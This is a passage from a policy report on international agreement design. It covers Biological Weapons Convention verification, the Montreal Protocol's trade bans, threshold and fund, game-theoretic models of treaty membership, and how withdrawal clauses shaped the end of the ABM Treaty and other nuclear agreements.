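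Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. The country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either could have helped the United States, which was trying to overthrow him and had placed spies on the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

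Coe and Vaynman's model fits the CWC fairly well, though they do not apply it to either convention. Routine inspections take place mostly at commercial plants that hold few military secrets. An international body carries them out, which Coe and Vaynman expect to help if both sides trust it. Managed access and restricted instruments further reduce the exposure. Challenge inspections could reach military bases, but governments have not used them.

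The model explains the BWC less well because it assumes that each state knows how much the other values the weapon. In 1972 the United States thought biological weapons were worth little and so accepted a treaty without inspections, while the Soviet Union valued them enough to build a huge secret industry.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, though they acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. False alarms could be very common in biology, because an inspector who finds a fermenter and a dangerous germ may be looking at a vaccine project. The experts who visited Biopreparat in 1991 had good access to several buildings and still could not get their hosts to admit what the equipment was for.

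### Weapons that look like ordinary industry

Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 military technologies by two features to find which ones cause this problem. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

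| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material and chemical weapons. States need close inspection and can often accept it | Biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons. Agreement usually fails |

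Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall there too. Of the five technologies they place in it, only biotechnology has an agreement, the BWC. They count the BWC as support for their theory because verification problems left it badly flawed.

That is reasonable, since the theory is about what makes agreements difficult and is not meant to predict every signature. But it is harder to refute if both a missing treaty and a weak one count as evidence for it.

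The chemical case raises a more serious doubt. Vaynman and Volpe treat both chemical and biological weapons as having few uses because only specialised military units handle them. They also describe both the chemical and biotechnology industries as closely integrated with the wider economy. On those descriptions, controls on the two technologies should face similar obstacles, yet the chemical weapons ban has a working inspection system and the biological weapons ban has none.

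Military and civilian chemistry are hard to tell apart, but less so than military and civilian biology, which probably explains part of the difference. Few factories have a peaceful reason to make sarin, but anthrax occurs in nature and many laboratories study it. Timing does not explain the difference, since governments finished the CWC and drafted the failed BWC protocol within a decade of each other, both after the Cold War.

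### Counting plants and laboratories

Biological weapons also require much smaller amounts of material than chemical ones. An army needs many tonnes of nerve gas to fight with it, so the CWC can ignore most small laboratories. A few kilograms of anthrax spores could threaten a city, and a small sample can grow into a large stock within weeks, so no tonnage threshold would separate a harmless laboratory from a dangerous one. Lewis recalls that early efforts at biological arms control considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs for weapons.

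The CWC's thresholds make roughly 5,000 industrial sites subject to routine inspection. The OPCW visits about 240 of them in a normal year, or one in twenty, and concentrates on the riskier ones. No comparable list exists for biology, and it would have to include universities and hospitals as well as companies. If it had 50,000 sites, the same number of visits would cover about one in 200. If inspectors could visit them all and wrongly suspected 1 percent, they would accuse 500 innocent laboratories.

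Even in chemistry, thresholds that ignore small quantities can miss dangerous ones. They are suited to finding an army's stockpile, but an assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which almost any competent laboratory could hide.

Governments also find it harder to find a partner in a field with many organisations. One trade association could speak for most of the American chemical industry, but no single body represents every biology start-up and university department. Governments can sometimes check a narrower point in the supply chain instead, such as the companies that make DNA to order. Screening those orders may stop some terrorists, but a government with its own laboratories could avoid the screening.

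### The biological convention in 2026

In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel doubted that AI could verify the treaty by itself but saw a political opening after decades of American reluctance.

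The proposal turned out to have little substance. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by an observer with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, describes the American presentation in Geneva that December. Officials suggested using AI to help countries complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. The main speaker mentioned verification at the end but did not connect it to AI. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help parties compare information but cannot create a verification system they have not agreed to.

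The slower official effort is a working group that the parties set up in 2022. It failed to finish its report in December 2025. Although Russia had praised Trump's idea, it blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting that followed. The group then scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026.

By the end of the August session, negotiators had five days of talks left to agree on recommendations in seven areas, including verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a system for reviewing new science but a continuing dispute over trade in biological materials and equipment. Some governments want easier access for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse risky exports. The treaty requires parties to share peaceful biology, but Shearer, Vahey and colleagues explain that each party decides what this involves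 because no protocol defines it.

Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures under the convention should also cover AI-enabled threats and attacks on agriculture and military equipment. That would address real gaps, but it would also mean more sites and activities to check.

When the working group met again in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded it that the BWC still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's recommendations are due to go to a review conference in 2027. A draft discussed in December 2025 proposed another working group to consider verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

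## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals

In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. By 1992 the Montreal Protocol's richer members had replaced the 50 percent cut with an almost complete ban. Every country eventually joined the protocol.

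### From a hypothesis to a hole

CFCs replaced refrigerants that were toxic or flammable, and manufacturers came to use them mainly in aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. A chlorine atom would destroy ozone in a series of reactions that left the atom free to start again, so a little chlorine could destroy a lot of ozone. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier. One 1971 estimate was that every 1 percent of ozone lost would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

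Nobody had yet observed any damage, but Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from most of them. Sunstein suggests that people acted because they could easily picture skin cancer and lost little by giving up spray cans. The public in most of Europe was fairly indifferent, and European governments relied on voluntary codes. In 1983 the United States proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which would have cost Americans almost nothing because they already had one. The talks had made no progress by the end of 1984.

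In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each southern spring, which no model had predicted. Spring levels had dropped by about 40 percent since 1957, and satellite data showed that the "hole" was as large as the United States.

The hole alarmed the public, but governments signed the protocol before scientists had settled what caused it. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in the winds or in the sun's activity. In a 1986 assessment, NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) concluded that large ozone losses would follow if CFC use kept growing. That forecast came from computer models, and nobody had yet clearly measured a loss outside Antarctica. Two weeks after the signing, researchers announced aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine. A NASA panel named CFCs as the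 main cause in March 1988.

### The figures put to Washington

In early 1987 officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about how strictly to limit CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted deep cuts, the White House budget office was sceptical, and some officials would accept only a freeze. The EPA estimated that, without controls, ozone loss would kill more than five million Americans through skin cancer by 2165 and cause over 25 million cases of cataract. Halving CFC use would reduce those figures to 200,000 deaths and two million cataract cases.

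| EPA estimates | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |

A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either industry's or the EPA's cost estimates. The Senate had also voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for strong action.

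Most of the deaths in the EPA's estimate were far in the future and depended on CFC use growing for decades. For comparison, Sunstein adapts a 1997 Canadian study that estimated 333,500 skin cancer deaths would be avoided worldwide by 2060. He also grants that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. But the expected cost was so low that the benefits to the United States would have exceeded it even if the EPA had overstated them a hundredfold.

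### DuPont changes sides

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest was DuPont, an American company, and Britain's main producer was Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In the 1970s a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative". ICI had great influence on the British government, which led the European opposition to controls. European producers had overtaken American ones after the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, so they had more to lose from a worldwide ban.

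In 1986 DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. DuPont had reason to think it would do better than its foreign rivals in substitutes. CFCs were also not very profitable, and bad publicity about them could harm the rest of its business. DuPont insisted that as many countries as possible take part, so that production would not move to countries outside the agreement. A treaty would at least bind its foreign competitors too, while new American rules might bind only American companies.

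Sunstein considers DuPont's motives unclear, and the timing does not fit the theory that it secretly had a substitute very well. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and in 1986 it still expected to need about five years to bring them to market. In early March 1988, almost six months after the signing in Montreal, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The NASA panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont probably gave up CFCs when it did because of the new evidence, while the prospect of selling substitutes made the decision affordable.

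ICI also changed its position, and by 1990 it saw commercial opportunities in substitutes. The European Community, once the main opponent of cuts, by then wanted a timetable for ending CFC production.

### The terms of 1987

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before the British report on Antarctica. The text published by the Czech Ministry of the Environment (2025) obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment, but it does not limit any chemical. It provides for research, data exchange and later protocols. Governments postponed the hard decisions until they knew more, much as Finke would leave the exit terms of an AI agreement to a later stage.

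At Montreal, the United States wanted a 95 percent cut and the European Community wanted a freeze. The compromise, published in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze five CFCs at their 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998. It also froze three halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The 50 percent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that doubted the science could therefore sign knowing they could argue against the cut later, but a few of them could not cancel it.

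Each limit applied to a total weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as one tonne, while a tonne of CFC-115 counted as 0.6. A country could therefore start by cutting whichever CFCs were cheapest to replace. The protocol limited consumption as well as production, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 had consumed 80.

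Some clauses met the needs of particular governments. The Soviet Union could add the output of factories already under construction to its 1986 baseline if it finished them by the end of 1990. The European Community's members could meet their consumption limits jointly.

A party could withdraw without giving a reason, but generally only after four years, and then with a year's notice. No party withdrew in the first three decades.

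The parties could also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They had to review the science at least every four years, and hundreds of scientists contributed to the latest review, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). If the parties could not reach consensus on a stricter limit, a two-thirds majority could adopt it, as long as that majority represented at least half of total consumption. The new limit normally took effect six months after formal notice and bound every party, including those that had voted against it, without needing ratification.

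| Where the parties met | Limit on CFCs for richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 percent cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

This procedure covered only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. To control new ones, the parties adopted amendments, which bound only the countries that ratified them. Even so, the quick procedure let governments accept a modest first cut in 1987 and revise it once the evidence improved.

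### Trade bans and the threshold

A country that stayed outside the protocol would still benefit from other countries' cuts. It could even gain business by making CFCs for customers who could no longer buy them at home. The economist Scott Barrett calls this shift of production to non-parties "leakage".

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties. Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from them within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Import bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, were to follow. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption, so every tonne it sold them counted against its own allowance. A non-party was exempt from the import bans if it showed that it was complying with the protocol's limits.

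The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states had ratified it and the ratifying parties together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Eleven small consumers could not bring the treaty into force by themselves, and the text did not name any country whose ratification was essential. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified, and the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

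Barrett's work on treaties helps explain why trade bans and a threshold work well together. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) studies identical states that decide whether to join an agreement that nobody can force them to keep. The example here has ten states and uses invented numbers. Each cut costs the state that makes it 3.5 and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 1. Members do whatever is best for the members as a group.

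A cut costs the state making it 3.5 and brings each state 1, so a state acting alone would lose 2.5 by cutting. Three members would not cut either, because each cut would bring them only 3 in total. With four members, each cut brings the group 4, so all four cut. Each member then gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop cutting and it would get nothing, so no member leaves.

A fifth state gets 4 by staying out and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, so four is the only stable size. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* defines an agreement as stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. With four members, the ten states together gain 26, but they would gain 65 if all ten joined.

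A larger group is possible if cuts cost more, but it achieves less. With a cost of 9.5, countries would gain from cutting only if all ten took part, so all ten would join, and each would gain just 0.5. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls it "depressing" that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains.

Now let each member ban trade with outsiders, and let each ban cost an outsider 0.5.

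| States already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, without bans | Payoff from staying out, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

With four members, a fifth state still does better outside. With five members, a sixth state gets the same payoff whether or not it joins. Once six have joined, every outsider gains by joining, and all ten end up as members with a payoff of 6.5 each. The bans make full membership stable, but the states could still get stuck at four.

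A ratification threshold solves this problem. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until six states have ratified it. A state that ratifies early loses nothing while it waits, and the sixth ratification raises each member's payoff from 0 to 2.5. The remaining four then have a reason to join. Joining is then an assurance problem, although cutting emissions without a treaty would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

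The model leaves out many things that mattered in 1987. Its states are identical, whereas the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. The model's states also choose only once, and no new evidence, cheaper substitutes or corporate lobbying can affect their choice. The model also assumes that trade bans don't harm the members that impose them. Real bans can, so outsiders may not believe a threat to impose them. Barrett argues that the threat was believable for CFCs because the bans also protected parties against leakage.

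It is hard to prove how much the bans mattered because, according to Barrett, the threat of them was enough and the parties never had to use them as a punishment. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalization was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. That fits Barrett's account, although countries that open their markets may also differ from others in ways that could explain the faster ratification.

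### China, India and the fund

The original protocol let developing countries delay each cut by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year and stayed below that level. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them in 1987, so they could have consumed 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world consumption in 1986.

Neither country signed. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 percent of its CFCs. The 1987 text promised to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes but committed no one to pay a particular sum.

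In London in 1990, the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and offered another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

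The payments also made the trade bans easier to defend. Suppose one of the ten states in the example values each cut at only 0.2, perhaps because skin cancer is rare among its people. If the other nine have joined, it gets 1.8 − 4.5 = −2.7 by staying out and 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 by joining. It will join, but it would have been better off without a treaty. A payment of 1.5 would cover its loss. Barrett makes the same point about fairness, and adds that payments still need enforcement, because rich countries have to get one another to pay.

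### The ozone layer since 1987

Global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent by the time Sunstein wrote, and their concentration in the atmosphere had been declining since 1994. When Russia said in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, the other parties hinted that they might restrict its trade. Barrett credits that threat with getting Russia to comply, though foreign money to close its CFC plants must have helped.

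The ozone layer recovers slowly because some CFCs stay in the air for a century or more. The size of the Antarctic hole also varies a lot with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the South Pole. If ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole could have been roughly 10 to 20 percent larger. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

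The protocol has no inspectors, and governments report their own figures. But scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and an unexpected rise means somebody is releasing them. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka found that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although governments had reported almost no production for years.

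Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. In 2019 a second team used these records to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to that region, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese government stepped up its enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

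Air monitoring thus exposed a violation that did not appear in official reports, but this took several years and relied partly on stations that happened to be downwind. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase. The WMO now warns that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

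### Was ozone an easy case?

The protocol may have succeeded mainly because the problem it addressed was easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists its advantages: a harm that people could understand, strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. The EPA's figures suggest that the United States would have gained $65 for every dollar it spent on cuts even if no other country had joined. In Barrett's example, by contrast, a state acting alone always loses. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a standard prisoner's dilemma, and notes that many countries reduced their CFCs earlier and further than the protocol required.

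Yet the same figures show why a treaty was needed. American action alone would have reduced the ozone loss expected by 2100 only from 50 to 49 percent, because other countries' use would have kept growing. Sunstein acknowledges that some of the early cuts may also have happened because governments and companies expected the treaty. He adds that American producers were keener to develop substitutes because they expected an international market for them. The treaty may therefore have lowered the cost of compliance.

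The problem didn't look easy to the negotiators either. They argued for about a decade without agreeing on any cuts, and European governments long thought the science too weak to justify the expense. Barrett accepts that conditions were unusually favourable but thinks protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

Climate change was harder from the start. Influential studies suggested that the United States would pay more than it gained under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. For the Montreal Protocol, Sunstein's rough estimate puts the world's costs to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, before counting any gains in health. In a response published with the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison understates the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis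 is an unreliable guide. Still, the perceived gap in costs helps explain why American governments supported one treaty and rejected the other.

The Kyoto Protocol's design made matters worse. It called for cuts averaging about 5 percent from industrial countries, covering only 2008 to 2012, and set no limits for developing countries. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to take part. Trade bans would have been hard to add because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and the amount released in making each product is hard to calculate.

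The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted more countries by letting each set its own target. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains that governments must announce targets but have no legal duty to meet them. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett argues that the agreement does not assure countries that others will act too.

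The favourable costs probably explain why the United States led, while the trade bans and the fund better explain why reluctant countries followed. The Protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which the parties agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), offers a partial test. HFCs replaced CFCs in many products. They do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so fear of skin cancer cannot account for the agreement. The amendment again combines a trade measure with a participation threshold, and the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* credits this structure with making ratification worthwhile for every country. But HFCs, like CFCs, come from a fairly small industry that can sell substitutes. The amendment suggests that the design can work for more than ozone, though it has not been tried on a product the whole economy depends on.

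## How four nuclear agreements ended

Since 2002, four agreements on nuclear weapons have ended or lost an important member. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, in June 2002. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

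### The law of leaving

Under Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the other parties consent or a right to leave is implied. If the right is implied, the state must give at least twelve months' notice under Article 56. Article 57 lets parties suspend a treaty if its terms allow it or if they all consent. The East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), printed these rules in English.

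Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, offers a narrower way out, which a state cannot use if its own breach caused the change. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *I am leaving EU*, note that legal scholars disagree about whether the article is valid and how it applies in practice.

Leaving a treaty lawfully is different from breaking it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) explains that a state that leaves has to announce its decision, whereas a state that cheats usually hides it. Because a lawful exit is not a breach, the other parties cannot punish it under the treaty, though they can withhold the benefits of membership or apply pressure by other means. Leaving ends only future obligations, so the state remains responsible for earlier violations. A state that ignores the treaty's conditions for leaving is still a party and is now in breach.

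Countries can still leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization, whose constitution also lacks one. All of them returned within a few years. The organisations then treated the departures as temporary absences, and some of the returning states paid part of the dues they had missed.

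### Extraordinary events

The partial test ban of 1963 introduced the extraordinary-events clause that most later arms treaties copied. The treaty has unlimited duration, and a party may leave only over extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" (Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1964).

*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) traces the origin of this wording. The negotiators discussed three grounds for leaving: a violation by another party, a threatening nuclear test by a country outside the treaty, and a nuclear explosion that nobody could attribute. Moscow did not want to name China or any other likely tester, and the vaguer phrase covered all three grounds.

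The NPT, signed in 1968, reused the clause and added two conditions. A departing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and state which events it considers extraordinary. The Soviet Union had thought an exit clause unnecessary because it believed a sovereign state could always leave, but the Americans said the Senate would insist on one. The clause also reassured West Germany and Italy, which did not want to give up nuclear weapons indefinitely when NATO might one day dissolve. Secretary of State Dean Rusk named the end of NATO as an event that could justify leaving.

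Other governments tried to change the grounds for withdrawal. Egypt wanted to limit them to cases such as a violation by another party, while Nigeria wanted to let a state leave if the treaty's aims were being frustrated or if a neighbour's refusal to join threatened its security. The final wording leaves the judgement to the departing state. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right is still conditional. Nielsen and Simpson take a middle position. They think the Security Council may review and judge a state's reasons but cannot veto its withdrawal. They add that the drafters apparently gave little thought to a state leaving unprovoked.

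### Why governments want a way out

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that governments may refuse a good agreement because they fear that changing circumstances will make it a bad one. An expiry date limits that risk by giving them a way out. If so, states should use expiry dates more when the future is uncertain and when they are more averse to risk. A random sample of agreements supported both predictions.

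Helfer applies similar reasoning to withdrawal clauses. If states can leave easily, more of them are likely to join, and they may accept stricter obligations. But they can also threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Their partners will expect this and put less effort into keeping the agreement. If leaving is too hard, some states will refuse to sign, and others will sign and later cheat.

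Long notice periods are one compromise. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), they should attract members by assuring each state that it can leave and by protecting it from sudden departures by others.

An example with invented numbers shows how the length of notice matters. Suppose a five-year agreement is worth 20 to a government if nothing goes wrong. There is a 25 percent chance that circumstances turn against the government soon after it signs, and from then on it loses 2 for each month it stays in the agreement. There is also a 25 percent chance that its partner wants to leave. In that case, the government would need twelve months to rebuild what it gave up, and it would lose 3 for each month of notice short of twelve.

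| Notice period | Expected loss from being trapped | Expected loss from the partner's exit | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 6.75 | 11.75 |
| 6 months | 3 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 months | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 24 months | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| No exit for five years | 30 | 0 | −10 |

The government would not sign an agreement it could not leave. The best notice period is twelve months, which is how long the government needs to respond. But if the harm from being trapped were 4 a month instead of 2, the government would prefer no notice period. The right notice period therefore depends on whether governments fear being trapped more than being caught unprepared.

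### What the samples show

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), the main study of real exit clauses, examined how a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of treaties, dealt with withdrawal. *Flexibility in International Agreements* (Helfer) reports that 60 percent of them had an exit clause. Human rights treaties almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months.

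Koremenos and Nau also classified the problem each treaty addressed. Notice periods tended to be longer where the parties had a strong incentive to cheat. Treaties tended to have longer waiting periods before anyone could give notice where governments mainly needed to make a promise believable. These patterns suggest that negotiators choose exit terms deliberately, but they do not show that the terms made the agreements last. Most of the treaties in the sample also had only two parties.

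The finding on notice periods fits arms control poorly. Rivals have strong reasons to cheat on limits to their weapons, yet the test ban, the NPT and New START all require only three months' notice to withdraw. Finke calculates that even four months, the period he suggests for an AI agreement, would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau studied. Nuclear powers may accept short notice because they worry more about being trapped in a treaty than about being surprised, since their existing arsenals protect them while they respond.

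Expiry dates are common too. In Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent*, the typical agreement in a random sample has a fixed duration. More than 80 percent of economic agreements do, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

States do withdraw from treaties, but not often. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties, or 3.5 percent, had ever had a member withdraw. After allowing for the growing number of ratifications, the rate of withdrawal had stayed about the same or fallen slightly. The count leaves out treaties between two countries, such as the ABM Treaty, and is weak evidence about arms control between great powers.

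Sunstein argued that constitutions should not let regions secede, because a ban helps everyone commit to staying together. Huysmans and Crombez object that a member may leave anyway, perhaps through a war, and that an exit clause need not make departure more likely if it makes leaving suitably difficult. When they compared federations and currency unions, they found no obvious relationship between exit clauses, departures and violence. That comparison is only loosely relevant to arms treaties, since states seldom have to fight to leave them.

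The four nuclear agreements offered very different ways out.

| Agreement | Who could leave | Notice | Reason required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Either party | Six months | Extraordinary events, with a statement |
| NPT, 1968 | Any party | Three months, to the parties and the Security Council | Extraordinary events, with a statement |
| Iran deal, 2015 | No withdrawal clause | None | None |
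| New START, 2010 | Either party | Three months | Extraordinary events, with a statement |

### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. A country that could shoot down most of its enemy's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the enemy would build more missiles to overwhelm the defences. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend no more than two sites each, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per site. They also promised not to build a nationwide defence or to develop systems based at sea, in the air or in space. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each.

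By 2001, President George W. Bush's administration wanted a defence against a small missile attack by a country such as North Korea. On 13 December, it gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups, not a Russian violation. The treaty allowed withdrawal in response to extraordinary events. It was doubtful that a danger that had been growing for years qualified, but the treaty left that judgement to the United States.

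Leaving the treaty was also much easier domestically than joining it had been. Two-thirds of the Senate had to approve the treaty in 1972, but Bush left it without asking the Senate. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case. According to Helfer, the conventional American view is that a president may lawfully leave a treaty without Congress.

Russia could not stop the withdrawal, and it did little to retaliate during the six-month notice period. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia had thousands of warheads, and for many years any American defence would be too small to stop them. The two governments used the time to negotiate the Moscow Treaty, signed on 24 May 2002. Each promised to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of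 2012. Putin had wanted a formal treaty and Bush had at first seen no need for one, so the signing gave Putin something to show for accepting the withdrawal. The Moscow Treaty had no inspection system of its own, and either side could leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events.

The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. This 1993 treaty would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it had never taken effect, partly because Russia had tied it to the survival of the ABM Treaty. By withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, the United States therefore lost a limit it had wanted. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a glider designed to evade missile defences, as Russia's answer to the American decision in 2001 to withdraw. He may have exaggerated the decision's influence,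 because work on such gliders began in the Soviet period.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses data on all treaties registered with the UN and finds that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Russia's quick signing of the Moscow Treaty with the United States does not fit this pattern, perhaps because Russia could not afford to avoid cutting its own arsenal and still needed the United States to cut too.

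### North Korea counts to ninety

The NPT allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members accept inspections by the IAEA. To win over Italy and West Germany, the drafters did not make the treaty permanent. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out the compromise, under which a conference would decide after 25 years how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

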